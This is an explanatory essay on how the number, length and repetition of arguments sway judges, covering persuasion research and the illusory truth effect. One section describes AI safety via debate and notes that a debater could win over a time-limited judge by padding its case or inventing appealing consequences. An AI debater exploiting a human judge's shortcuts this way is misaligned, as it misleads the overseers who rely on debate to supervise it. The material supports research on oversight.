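# How the Number and Repetition of Arguments Affect Persuasion

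## What a judge has to go on when there are too many arguments to check

People sometimes agree with a position because the arguments for it are good, but they may also agree because there are many arguments or because they have heard the claim before. The number-of-arguments effect is greater agreement with a message because it contains more arguments. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing or hearing it before. Social psychologists have studied both for about half a century, at first mostly with students who read short messages or lists of trivia. These effects matter to anyone who has to choose between two sides without time to check everything they say, such as a juror or a voter. Since 2018 they have also mattered in AI research, because some researchers want to supervise AI systems by having two of them argue for opposite answers before a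 judge.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a town can safely reopen an old footbridge. One side makes three claims and the other makes twenty. Checking a claim means phoning an engineer or finding a repair record, and the judge has time to check five. She can check all three claims on the short side and two of the twenty, or use all five checks on the long side and still leave fifteen claims unchecked. If four of the twenty are false and she picks at random, she will miss all four 63% of the time with two checks and 28% of the time with five. On the short side, three checks are enough to find any false claim.

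A judge can assess the claims she doesn't check by counting them, noticing which sound familiar, extrapolating from the ones she did check, watching which ones the other side disputes, or asking who is speaking. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes a similar situation, using an invented cigarette advertisement that lists "20 reasons" to prefer one brand. A smoker over fifty might read the list for information about tar. Petty and Cacioppo call this elaboration, which means thinking about the content of the arguments. A teenager who doesn't smoke, and has no stake in the matter, might briefly think better of the brand just because the list is long. For the teenager, the number of reasons is a peripheral cue, a feature that can persuade without any scrutiny of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo don't treat this shortcut as foolish, because people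 receive far more messages than they could examine and have to choose which ones deserve the effort.

### Number, length, repetition and sources

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, while an argument is one or more claims offered as a reason for a conclusion. A side that makes twenty claims may therefore have far fewer than twenty arguments. For example, "the deck dates from 2019", "the deck is oak" and "oak lasts for decades" are three claims that together make one argument that the deck is sound.

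Experiments that add arguments usually add length as well. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) varied length while keeping the number of arguments the same. All their readers got three arguments against preserving the environment. Each argument ran to about 160 words in the long version and between 70 and 85 in the short version, with essentially the same information. Any difference between the two groups therefore cannot be due to the number of arguments. In experiments that compare a few arguments with many and let the text grow accordingly, some of the apparent effect of number could be an effect of length.

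Repetition means making the same claim again without adding a new reason. It may be verbatim or keep only the gist. "The bridge passed its inspection" and "inspectors passed the bridge" are the same claim, but a judge who counts sentences will count two. A debater can therefore make one argument look like several by rewording it well.

The number of sources is another separate matter. All twenty claims might come from one consultant's report or from twenty witnesses. A single claim might come from three engineers who each examined the bridge, or from three who read the same newspaper article. When several people make the same claim, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently.

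### Two kinds of experiment

Most of the evidence on the number of arguments comes from experiments in which people read or hear a message and then state their attitude. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, Chaiken (1980) gave students at the University of Massachusetts the transcript of an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Students in a pretest had tended to reject both positions. Some transcripts contained six supporting arguments, and others contained two that Chaiken drew at random from the six so that the short messages would not consist of unusually good or bad ones. Students then marked their agreement on a 15-point scale and spent three minutes listing the thoughts they'd had about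 the transcript. The number-of-arguments effect is the difference in agreement between the two-argument and six-argument groups. The listed thoughts give some indication of whether a student had engaged with the content.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) tested the effect of repetition in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They asked students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible but obscure enough that few students would know the answer. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and only some of the statements appeared every time.

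Later studies mostly split the procedure into an exposure phase and a test phase. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), for example, participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. Then, immediately and again after a day, a week and a month, they rated 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). If a group gives the old statements an average of 4.8 and the new ones 4.3, the illusory truth effect is half a point. Participants sorted the statements at first instead of judging them because a question about truth at that stage might have made them sceptical from then on. Other studies compare the ratings that the same statement receives at exposure and at test, so figures from different studies are not always directly comparable (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence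 for an illusory truth effect*).

Both designs differ somewhat from the bridge judge's situation. Chaiken's students heard only one side of questions with no agreed right answer, so a student who agreed more after six arguments had not necessarily made a mistake. Truth-rating experiments use statements that are true or false, but the statements are not offered in support of a conclusion. Participants in both designs usually have no way to check what they are told.

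### Strong arguments, weak arguments and involvement

To test whether people respond to the quality of arguments or only to their number, experimenters need both strong and weak arguments. They usually identify these with a pretest, in which they instruct readers to think about a set of arguments and write down their thoughts. Arguments that draw mostly favourable thoughts count as strong, and those that draw mostly unfavourable ones count as weak.

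In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version relied on statistics, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who took the exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were the same length, to keep students from judging the message by its size.

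If strong arguments are defined as the ones thoughtful readers like, we learn little from an experiment in which thoughtful readers prefer strong arguments. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe compared it to finding out that bachelors are unmarried. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) partly answers this worry about circularity. In this study, two judges took eighteen of the exam arguments and asked standard critical questions about each, such as whether something else could explain a reported rise in grades. The answers counted against the strong arguments 3% of the time and against the weak ones 25% of the time. So the pretest does seem to measure something besides popularity, at least in this much-used set of materials.

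The same figures also show that a "weak" argument can be only mildly weak, since the weak arguments held up under most of the questions. A weak argument can also rest on a true claim. The friend with the prestigious job may well exist, and the claim would then pass the kind of check the bridge judge makes, even though it is almost no evidence about whether the exam is a good idea.

Experimenters also try to raise or lower elaboration by varying involvement, which is how much the issue, or the judgment about it, matters to the person. Petty and colleagues told half their students that the exam might come in the following year and the other half that it might come in ten years, long after they had left. Chaiken led students to expect a later discussion of either the topic they had just read about or a different one. Expecting to discuss the same topic gives people a reason to form an opinion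 they can defend, even if the topic doesn't affect them much. These manipulations change involvement by degrees. On an 11-point scale, the Missouri students in the "next year" group rated their likelihood of facing the exam at 5.5, compared with 2.7 in the other group.

Involvement supplies motivation, but Petty and Cacioppo hold that elaboration also takes ability. The bridge judge cares about the answer but runs out of time, so we may not learn much about her from experiments that vary only how much people care. Wood and colleagues came closer to measuring ability. One or two weeks before showing people the message, they gave them two minutes to list what they knew about preserving the environment and another two to list what they had done about it.

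### How to read an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out individual answers are around their average. If readers of a long message average 9 on a 15-point scale, readers of a short one average 8, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 0.25. Many papers report *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.

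By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns against applying these labels rigidly, since a treatment that reliably reduced suicides with a *d* of 0.1 would be well worth having. For social psychology, *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites lower benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65.

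An effect size can be easier to understand as a comparison between pairs of people. *Not normal* describes the common language effect size, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group. It is 50% when there is no effect. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, it equals Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 56% for a *d* of 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and 71% for 0.8. Even with a medium effect (*d* = 0.5), the person from the higher-scoring group has the lower score in more than a third of pairs. An effect of that size would probably change the bridge judge's decision only if she was already close to undecided.

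The same raw difference can also look small or fairly substantial depending on which measure of effect size a paper reports. Henderson and colleagues wanted to be able to detect a change of a tenth of a point on their seven-point scale. They put this at a *d* of about 0.20, but at a *d*z of about 0.34, which is calculated by dividing by the spread of participants' difference scores.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

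AI researchers expect to face a problem like the bridge judge's, because AI systems may come to answer questions that people cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that people could supervise such systems by judging arguments between them. Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making a limited number of short statements. A person who knows less than they do then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to find the weak point in its opponent's case and press it until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. Whether this favours the truth depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however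 many there are, whereas human competitive debaters lose credit for arguments they leave unanswered. Under the one-flaw rule, the side with twenty claims about the bridge would have given its opponent twenty targets, though Irving and colleagues thought that human judges might find the rule unintuitive. Researchers have since begun to test debate with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges assessed disputed claims about COVID-19, and the study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

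### Four views of the judge's problem

According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people are persuaded by the content of arguments when they think hard about them and by simple cues when they don't. If the bridge judge is not thinking hard, she will therefore tend to count the claims she cannot check and lean towards the side with twenty. Another account is based on processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information. A claim she has met before is easier to take in, and she mistakes that ease for truth. On this account, making one claim twenty times sways her in a way that making twenty new claims does not. She may also be right to lean. If true conclusions tend to have more reasons in their favour, or if separate sources keep arriving at the same claim, then number and repetition are evidence and she would be wrong to ignore them. A long list may also hurt the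 side that offers it, because the weak arguments reduce the effect of the strong ones. More than one of these accounts could be true, of different judges or of the same judge at different times.

What would help a judge faced with twenty claims depends on why their number sways her. If she counts them only because she isn't putting in the effort to assess them, careful thought should solve the problem. It may help much less if she is swayed by a feeling of ease that she doesn't notice, and if the number of claims is real evidence, there is less to correct in the first place. A reply from the other side could expose the bad claims, but the opponent also has limited time and has to repeat a claim to deny it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, can read all twenty claims in seconds and does not get bored, so it might not need to count them. But it might count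 them anyway, since it learned to judge arguments largely from what people have written.

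## The view that people count arguments when they are not thinking hard

Petty and Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) to explain why persuasion experiments had produced conflicting results. By the 1970s, experiments had shown that an expert speaker could persuade people more than a non-expert, about as much, or less, and the results for almost every other variable studied were similarly mixed. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo argue that a variable's effect depends on how much the audience thinks about the message. A longer list of arguments should therefore help a speaker with some audiences and may hurt with others.

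### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want their attitudes to be correct but vary in how much work they are willing or able to do. If the Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform, one person might go to the library, consult tax lawyers and rework her own taxes under the new rules. Another might support the reform because he trusts the Secretary. The model's continuum goes from no thought about the arguments to a complete assessment of every one, and such people fall at different points on it.

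How hard someone thinks about a message depends on their motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the message is personally relevant or when they have a high need for cognition, which is a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Their ability depends on their prior knowledge, how distracted they are and how easy the message is to understand. Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of the model lists the number of arguments as a cue but puts repetition under ability, presumably because hearing an argument again gives people another chance to think about it.

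In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, people persuaded through the central route think carefully about the arguments, while people persuaded through the peripheral route rely on cues. According to one of the theory's seven postulates, the same variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much people think and in what direction. The number of arguments could plausibly do all three. Ten good reasons to reopen the bridge give a careful judge more to approve of than two would. They might also impress a judge who has barely read them, and might make a third judge read more closely or give up halfway.

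Another postulate is that cues become relatively more important as people's motivation or ability to scrutinize arguments falls. The exam study by Petty and colleagues had already found this pattern for expertise. Students who thought the exam might affect them responded to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded to the speaker's expertise. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a similar result from a 1983 study that used a magazine advertisement for a fictitious product. Readers who expected to choose that kind of product soon were influenced by the quality of the advertisement's claims, while the rest were influenced by whether a celebrity endorsed it.

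According to the last postulate, attitudes formed mostly by thinking about arguments should last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing arguments than attitudes formed mostly from cues. If so, someone who agrees with a message because it is long should be fairly easy to win back. That makes the effect of length somewhat less worrying in politics or advertising, where people often have months to hear the other side. It helps less with the bridge judge, because she decides once and a debater needs her agreement only until then.

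### The rule that length implies strength

The ELM allows the number of arguments to work as a cue, but that alone doesn't explain why people would take a large number as a good sign. Chaiken's theory offers a reason, which is that people who aren't examining a message closely apply heuristics, simple rules they have learned from experience. Chaiken found signs of this among uninvolved students. Wood and colleagues explain how a rule about length could arise. Someone who has usually found that strong messages come with longer and more detailed arguments than weak ones may learn that length implies strength, and can then apply that rule to messages she hasn't assessed.

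A heuristic is a narrower idea than a peripheral cue. Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route also includes attitude changes that involve no rule, such as liking a product more because its advertisement plays pleasant music. Chaiken expects people to use heuristics and careful analysis at the same time, so a judge might read every argument and still give some credit for length.

A learned rule is only as reliable as the experience it came from. Someone who mostly reads messages from people who write at length when they have a lot to say might reasonably learn to trust long messages. The rule would mislead her if a debater padded his case to exploit it.

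### Three arguments or nine

Researchers knew before 1984 that more arguments could produce more agreement. The Rotman School of Management describes a study in which participants imagined they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defence. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier they thought the defendant, and additional defence arguments had the opposite effect. The participants may or may not have been counting, since someone who weighed each argument on its merits would also tend to move towards the side with more good arguments.

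Petty and Cacioppo tried to separate these explanations in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). A Japanese-language summary of the paper, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), describes the design of one of its two experiments. The topic was again a compulsory exam for final-year students. The 168 students each read three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, and learned that the exam might begin the next year or in ten years. Petty and Cacioppo kept the strong and weak arguments similar in other respects, such as how hard they were to understand. The students then rated the exam on four nine-point scales (good or bad, beneficial or harmful, wise or foolish, favourable or unfavourable) and listed their thoughts.

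When the exam was ten years away, nine arguments produced more agreement than three, and the strength of the arguments made no reliable difference. When the exam was a year away, strength mattered and number had no overall effect, because two opposite effects cancelled out. Involved students agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three, but less with nine weak arguments than with three. If Petty and Cacioppo had used only a mixture of strong and weak arguments, they might have concluded that involved students don't respond to number at all.

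The experiment can distinguish between the two explanations because they make different predictions about weak arguments. Both predict that nine strong arguments will persuade more than three, because there are more good reasons to find and also more reasons to count. With weak arguments, a reader who thinks about the content has nine chances to object instead of three, so she should end up less convinced, while a reader who only goes by the number of arguments should end up more convinced. Nine weak arguments persuaded the uninvolved students more than three did, and persuaded the involved students less.

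Therefore, adding arguments persuades people regardless of the arguments' quality only when those people aren't thinking hard. The Fisher College of Business advises that adding arguments of any quality helps with an unmotivated audience, but adding weak ones puts a motivated audience off. A debater who doesn't know whether the judge is motivated would be taking a risk by adding weak arguments.

The paper's other experiment is closer to real debate, since few people have nine strong arguments or would choose to give nine weak ones. Students read a case for raising tuition that contained three strong arguments, three weak arguments, or all six. The six-argument message was the most persuasive when the issue had little personal relevance, but not when it was highly relevant.

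The six-argument message contains the same three strong arguments as the shorter message and adds only weak ones, which thoughtful readers tend to dislike. A student who assesses the content therefore gains no further reason to agree and may find some reasons to object. Only a student who judges by quantity should prefer the longer message, because it has twice as many arguments. Psychologists disagree about why weak arguments might reduce the effect of strong ones for careful readers, and averaging is one possible explanation.

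Neither experiment shows that people literally count arguments, since uninvolved students could have been responding to length. The main experiment was also fairly small for its eight conditions. If Petty and Cacioppo divided their students equally, each condition had 21. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true *d* is about 0.9, which is a very large effect in social psychology. The comparison between three and nine arguments among uninvolved students is more sensitive, because the strong and weak conditions can be combined to make two groups of 42, but the true *d* would still have to be about 0.6 for the same chance of detection. The pattern fits the theory neatly, but the experiment was too small to estimate precisely how much difference six more arguments make.

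### Longer versions of the same arguments

Wood and colleagues kept the number of arguments at three in their experiment on the environment, so they could examine length separately from number. Of the 120 students in the analysis, the 39 who had listed fewer than four facts and actions beforehand formed the low-knowledge group, the 40 who had listed more than six formed the high-knowledge group, and the other 41 fell in between.

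The students rated their opinions on a 15-point scale, from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable). Their average rose from 2.18 to 4.21 after they read arguments against preservation. The averages for each group after reading were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more agreement with the message.

| Knowledge of the topic | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
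|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Students who knew little agreed about a point and a half more with the wordier version, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among those who knew a lot, length changed agreement by about a tenth of a point, and strong arguments produced about a point more agreement than weak ones. We would expect this if people use their knowledge to judge the content and rely on length when they lack it.

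The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest. Length had a significant effect only in the low-knowledge group, but this doesn't establish that the effect was larger there than in the other groups. That would require a significant interaction between length and knowledge, and the overall interaction was not significant (*p* < .17). Each average in the table comes from only 8 to 14 students, so an interaction would have to be large to be detected. The Fisher College of Business says that highly knowledgeable audiences care only about the strength of an argument and not its length, but Wood and colleagues' data are too limited to support such a firm statement.

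Students with little knowledge also seem to have noticed differences in argument quality that they didn't use in forming their opinions. On a 15-point measure of the message's validity, they rated the strong arguments between 10 and 11 and the weak ones between 6 and 7. Their opinions did not follow these ratings, and if anything the weak arguments moved them slightly more. Wood and colleagues suggest that the students could spot superficial signs of quality, such as statistics and reputable sources, but weren't confident enough in these judgments to act on them. If so, asking a judge whether she can tell good arguments from bad ones won't reveal whether length is swaying her.

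Students in all three groups rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long, but the better-informed students didn't change their opinions of preservation as a result. Wood and colleagues take this as support for Chaiken's view that the two kinds of processing can happen together.

Students came to this experiment with different amounts of knowledge, so effects that seem due to knowledge could be due to something else. In a pretest, people who could list more about the topic also tended to care about it more (a correlation of .51), which makes it hard to separate ability from motivation. Wood and colleagues checked whether the lists simply identified people who were generally more stubborn or thoughtful. The number of items that students could list about an unrelated topic, psychological research, did not predict how much they changed their minds about preservation.

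### Circularity and the meaning of strength

O'Keefe's charge of circularity applies to some of these results more than to others. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* makes the related complaint that ELM researchers have used argument quality as a convenient methodological tool without explaining why some arguments persuade better than others.

The circularity objection holds for involved students' preference for strong arguments over weak ones. It also partly applies to their response to nine weak arguments, because a reader who dislikes three such arguments will probably dislike nine. But the pretest definition of strength doesn't imply that uninvolved students will ignore quality, let alone that they will agree more with nine weak arguments than with three, so those results could easily have been different. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the part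 of the theory that matters most for a judge who isn't thinking hard.

Distraction experiments provide some evidence of a different kind. Simply Psychology describes work from the 1960s and 1970s in which distraction made strong messages less persuasive and could make weak ones more persuasive. According to the ELM, people persuade themselves through their own thoughts, and distraction interrupts both the favourable thoughts that a strong message would produce and the objections that a weak one would provoke. Because the experimenters controlled the distraction, they did not have to infer how much people were thinking from whether they preferred strong arguments.

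A different complaint is that "strong" mixes how good an argument's promised outcome would be with how likely it is. If someone argues that reopening the bridge would cut the walk to the hospital by twenty minutes, a judge can ask how good that would be and how likely it is to happen. Areni and Lutz called the first argument valence and the second argument strength, and their experiment for *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988) suggested that earlier ELM studies had confounded the two. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* reports their finding that the standard messages differed in valence but not in strength. Many later studies borrowed the same materials, so the problem would affect them too.

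Students who expected to face the exam may have responded to how attractive its promised benefits were, which a reader can do without asking whether the evidence supports them. If so, a debater could win over even an attentive judge with appealing consequences that he had made up. The standard strong arguments also stood up better to critical questions, so they differ from the weak ones in more than appeal. They may be both better supported and more appealing, with readers responding mainly to the appeal. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied valence, strength and involvement separately and found that texts whose arguments had strong valence were more persuasive.

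Critics also say that the ELM is too flexible to test. If the number of arguments can serve as an argument, a cue or an influence on thinking, a researcher can pick whichever role fits the data. Researchers often make this worse by treating a preference for strong arguments as proof that people were thinking, when the theory is supposed to predict that preference. I find this criticism more persuasive against explanations offered after the fact than against the 1984 experiments, in which Petty and Cacioppo set involvement themselves and predicted beforehand how the number of arguments would affect persuasion at each level. A rival theory, which holds that a single process handles both easy and difficult evidence, can fit much of the same data.

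### Disputes over involvement

In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (1986), Stiff offered an alternative based on Daniel Kahneman's elastic capacity model of attention. In this model, people have more attention available as a task demands more of it, up to a limit. Someone who becomes more involved might then take in more of both the arguments and the cues. Stiff read the ELM as denying this and used a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, to argue that Kahneman's model fitted better.

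Petty and three colleagues replied in 1987 that Stiff had misdescribed the theory, which doesn't require people to process either arguments or cues and ignore the other. The wording of the trade-off postulate supports them, since it describes cues as becoming only "relatively" less important as scrutiny increases. But if a careful reader can still use cues, the ELM doesn't imply that careful thought will stop the number of arguments from affecting her. It predicts that the effect will be smaller relative to the effect of content, but doesn't specify how much smaller.

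Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly raised a further problem in their meta-analysis *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (1989). They divided involvement into three kinds. People can be involved because an issue touches their values, because it affects an outcome they care about, or because they want to make a good impression with the opinion they express. People whose values were at stake were generally harder to persuade. The ELM's pattern appeared mainly when an outcome was at stake, as with an exam the following year. In those studies, higher involvement made strong arguments more persuasive, but its tendency to make weak arguments less persuasive was somewhat inconsistent.

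Petty and Cacioppo answered in 1990 that the ELM could explain these results without separate kinds of involvement. People with strong values on an issue may think about it just as hard, but with a bias towards what they already believe, and one of the model's postulates covers biased thinking. They also tend to differ from other people in their knowledge and initial attitudes. This answer is reasonable, and it means that making people care more about a question won't necessarily make them better judges of it. A judge who has opposed the bridge for years may scrutinise the twenty claims in its favour and accept the three against it without checking them.

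The inconsistent result for weak arguments is perhaps more important here. A debater who adds weak arguments takes a risk only if attentive judges hold them against him. If those judges sometimes disregard weak arguments, adding them would do him little harm with attentive judges and still help him with inattentive ones.

*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports two experiments in which people with more at stake distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments. In the first, this was true only of people who said they knew little about the topic, and the second found the same when the experimenter varied how much people knew. This seems to conflict with Wood and colleagues, who found that knowledgeable students were the ones who responded to argument strength. The two findings could both be right if knowledgeable people evaluate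 arguments against what they know whatever the stakes, while people who know less need a reason to make the effort. If so, higher stakes might help people who know little about a topic to judge arguments, provided they have the time and ability to assess what they read.

### Later tests

The finding that argument quality matters more when people think harder has held up reasonably well. According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter combined 134 effects and broadly confirmed it. Large replications have had more mixed results, although they compared people who differ in need for cognition rather than varying involvement.

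FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, describes the test in Many Labs 3, a project that repeated several well-known studies at many universities. The 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones (*d* of roughly 0.37). The original study had also found a larger difference among people who enjoy thinking, but Many Labs 3 found no reliable sign of that.

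Petty and Cacioppo responded that the replication had limitations that might have hidden the effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and found the interaction in 2017. Other researchers tested the revised procedure, which was a useful check because Petty is one of the theory's creators. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports their attempt, with 1,219 participants in nine locations. They also found the interaction, but it was much smaller than in the 2017 study. It accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in attitudes that the other factors left unexplained (*f*² = 0.025). People who enjoy thinking do seem to be more sensitive to argument quality, but knowing that a judge enjoys thinking would barely help us predict how she will respond to a particular case.

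All of these later tests compare strong arguments with weak ones. They support the claim that people who think more respond more to quality, but they don't test whether people who think less respond more to number. Evidence for that second claim comes largely from small experiments in the 1980s, and at least one study from the same decade, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared three arguments with nine and found no significant effect.

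## The view that repetition makes a claim feel true

The ELM can explain why nine arguments impress someone who isn't thinking hard, but it doesn't specifically explain why people believe a single claim more the second time they encounter it. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino began research on that question with trivia statements, such as the true "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (the capybara is a rodent).

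In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) report that students rated repeated statements as truer with each of the three sessions of their experiment. The ratings rose about equally for true and false statements. If the students had looked up the answers between sessions, their ratings should have risen for the true statements and fallen for the false ones.

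### Familiarity, ease and links in memory

Suppose a debater tells a judge in the morning that inspectors passed a bridge, and repeats it in the afternoon. According to the familiarity account, the claim feels familiar the second time, even if she doesn't remember where she heard it. Because people mostly try to tell the truth, having heard a claim before is normally modest evidence for it, so she rates it as more likely to be true. Henderson and colleagues, who followed the effect over a month, note that thinking a statement is a repeat may matter more than whether it is one.

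According to the fluency account, people judge whether a repeated claim is true by how easily they process it. In their experience, true statements have tended to be easier to process, so they treat ease as a sign of truth. Some support comes from experiments without repetition, in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in a readable font or in speech that was easy to understand. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) notes that later attempts to produce the effect by changing the visual contrast of the text have had mixed results.

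Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a third explanation in 2017, called the referential theory. The words in a statement call up concepts in memory, and people judge the statement by how many of those concepts are linked and how well the links fit together. For someone who knows nothing about capybaras, reading the false statement that they are marsupials creates a link between the two concepts. On the second reading the link is already there, so the statement seems truer. The statement is also easier to process, but on this theory that ease is a by-product of the links.

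The familiarity and fluency accounts both predict that the effect will shrink over time, so testing people after different delays does little to distinguish them. Changing the statement's wording or meaning is more informative. For example, if the judge first hears "inspectors passed the bridge", she might later hear a paraphrase, such as "the bridge got through its safety check", or a contradiction, such as "inspectors failed the bridge".

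| What repetition strengthens | Paraphrase | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Ease or familiarity of the wording | Little or no gain | Gain, since most of the words are the same |
| Ease or familiarity of the concepts | Gain | Gain |
| Coherent links between concepts | Gain | Loss |

Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, review three small studies that bear on these predictions. Silva and colleagues (45 participants) found that reading a statement raised the ratings of a paraphrase that shared few of its words and lowered the ratings of a reworded contradiction. Garcia-Marques and colleagues (58 participants) found that contradictions lost credibility when the test came immediately after the first reading. Unkelbach and Rom (89 participants) found a similar loss. Their participants also responded to the contradictions faster than to new statements, which suggests that the contradictions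 were easier to process. Ease of processing alone would have made the contradictions seem truer, so it can't explain why people believed them less.

Neither Silva and colleagues nor Unkelbach and Rom warned people that some of the statements might be false, which is a weakness in both studies. Both asked people to make judgments such as how interesting the statements were, and someone rating how interesting a piece of trivia is may reasonably assume that it is true. Garcia-Marques and colleagues did give a warning.

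### Effects on claims that people had not seen

Mikell and Powell wanted to know whether repetition changes what people believe or only how a statement feels. A feeling of ease should matter only when the same statement, or a similar one, comes up later, but a belief also affects other beliefs. Someone who really comes to believe that no American astronaut has died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 should also doubt that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, she has to work out that Columbia carried astronauts and that they would have died. The two statements share few words, and the first has no obvious way of making the second harder to read.

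They wrote 24 pairs of this kind about history. The first statement in each pair, the premise, was false. It contradicted a true statement in half the pairs, as in the Columbia example, and implied a false one in the other half. For example, "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903" implies that the race took place during both world wars. Participants saw some of the premises, did something else for a few minutes, and then rated the implied and contradicted statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". If premises only make the statements feel easier or more familiar, truth ratings for both kinds should rise or stay the same. If people partly believe the premises, ratings should rise for implied statements and fall for contradicted ones.

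All three preregistered experiments found the second pattern. In the first, most participants saw the premises in a true-or-false quiz, so those who marked a premise as true may have felt they had to answer consistently later. In the second, therefore, 286 people rated only how interesting each statement was, after being told that some were false. In the third, 475 people picked which of two statements the average person would find more believable, with a reminder each time that either could be false. The result held when Mikell and Powell removed participants who suspected a hidden purpose or guessed what it was.

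The effects were small. Mikell and Powell also ran a simpler analysis that sorted every answer into "true" or "false". They estimated that seeing a premise that implied a statement would raise a person's chance of calling the statement true from 50% to about 57% in the second experiment and about 53% in the third. The uncertainty range for the third experiment includes zero effect, although the main analysis of the same data just excludes it.

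If seeing a premise made people believe it, they should also have rated that premise as truer than premises they hadn't seen. The main test in the first experiment found no such difference, but a secondary test, which compared each person's earlier and later ratings of the same premises, did find a rise. The second experiment found a clear illusory truth effect for the premises, and the third didn't measure one. The second experiment is therefore the best evidence for a change of belief, because both effects appeared together and nobody had to commit to an answer beforehand.

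Mikell and Powell conclude that people come to partly believe an idea just by considering it, even when they know it could be false. They think this happens alongside the effect of ease. The referential theory could probably account for their results too, since a new link in memory might conflict with related ones. Either way, a debater who says once that nobody has touched the bridge since 2010 might make the judge slightly less willing to believe a later witness who describes repairing it in 2019, even if the debater never mentions the repair.

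### Faster reading, a lean towards "true" and gathering evidence

Psychologists can also learn something from how long people take to answer. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The running total *x* starts at a point *z* between 0 and *a*. The person answers "false" if the total reaches 0 first and "true" if it reaches *a* first. In each short interval d*t*, the total changes by

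d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

where *v* is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up towards "true", and *s* d*W* is random noise. The time a person takes is the time to reach a boundary plus a nondecision time, which covers things like reading the statement and pressing the key.

Repetition could raise the share of "true" answers through the starting point or the drift rate. With no drift, the chance of answering "true" is *z*/*a*, so moving the starting point from 50% to 55% of the way to the "true" boundary raises that chance from 50% to 55%, even though the person has considered no evidence. A higher drift rate means that the statement itself seems to provide stronger support for answering "true". A shorter nondecision time only makes people answer faster. Each change affects the distribution of response times differently, so researchers can tell them apart by fitting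 the model to those times.

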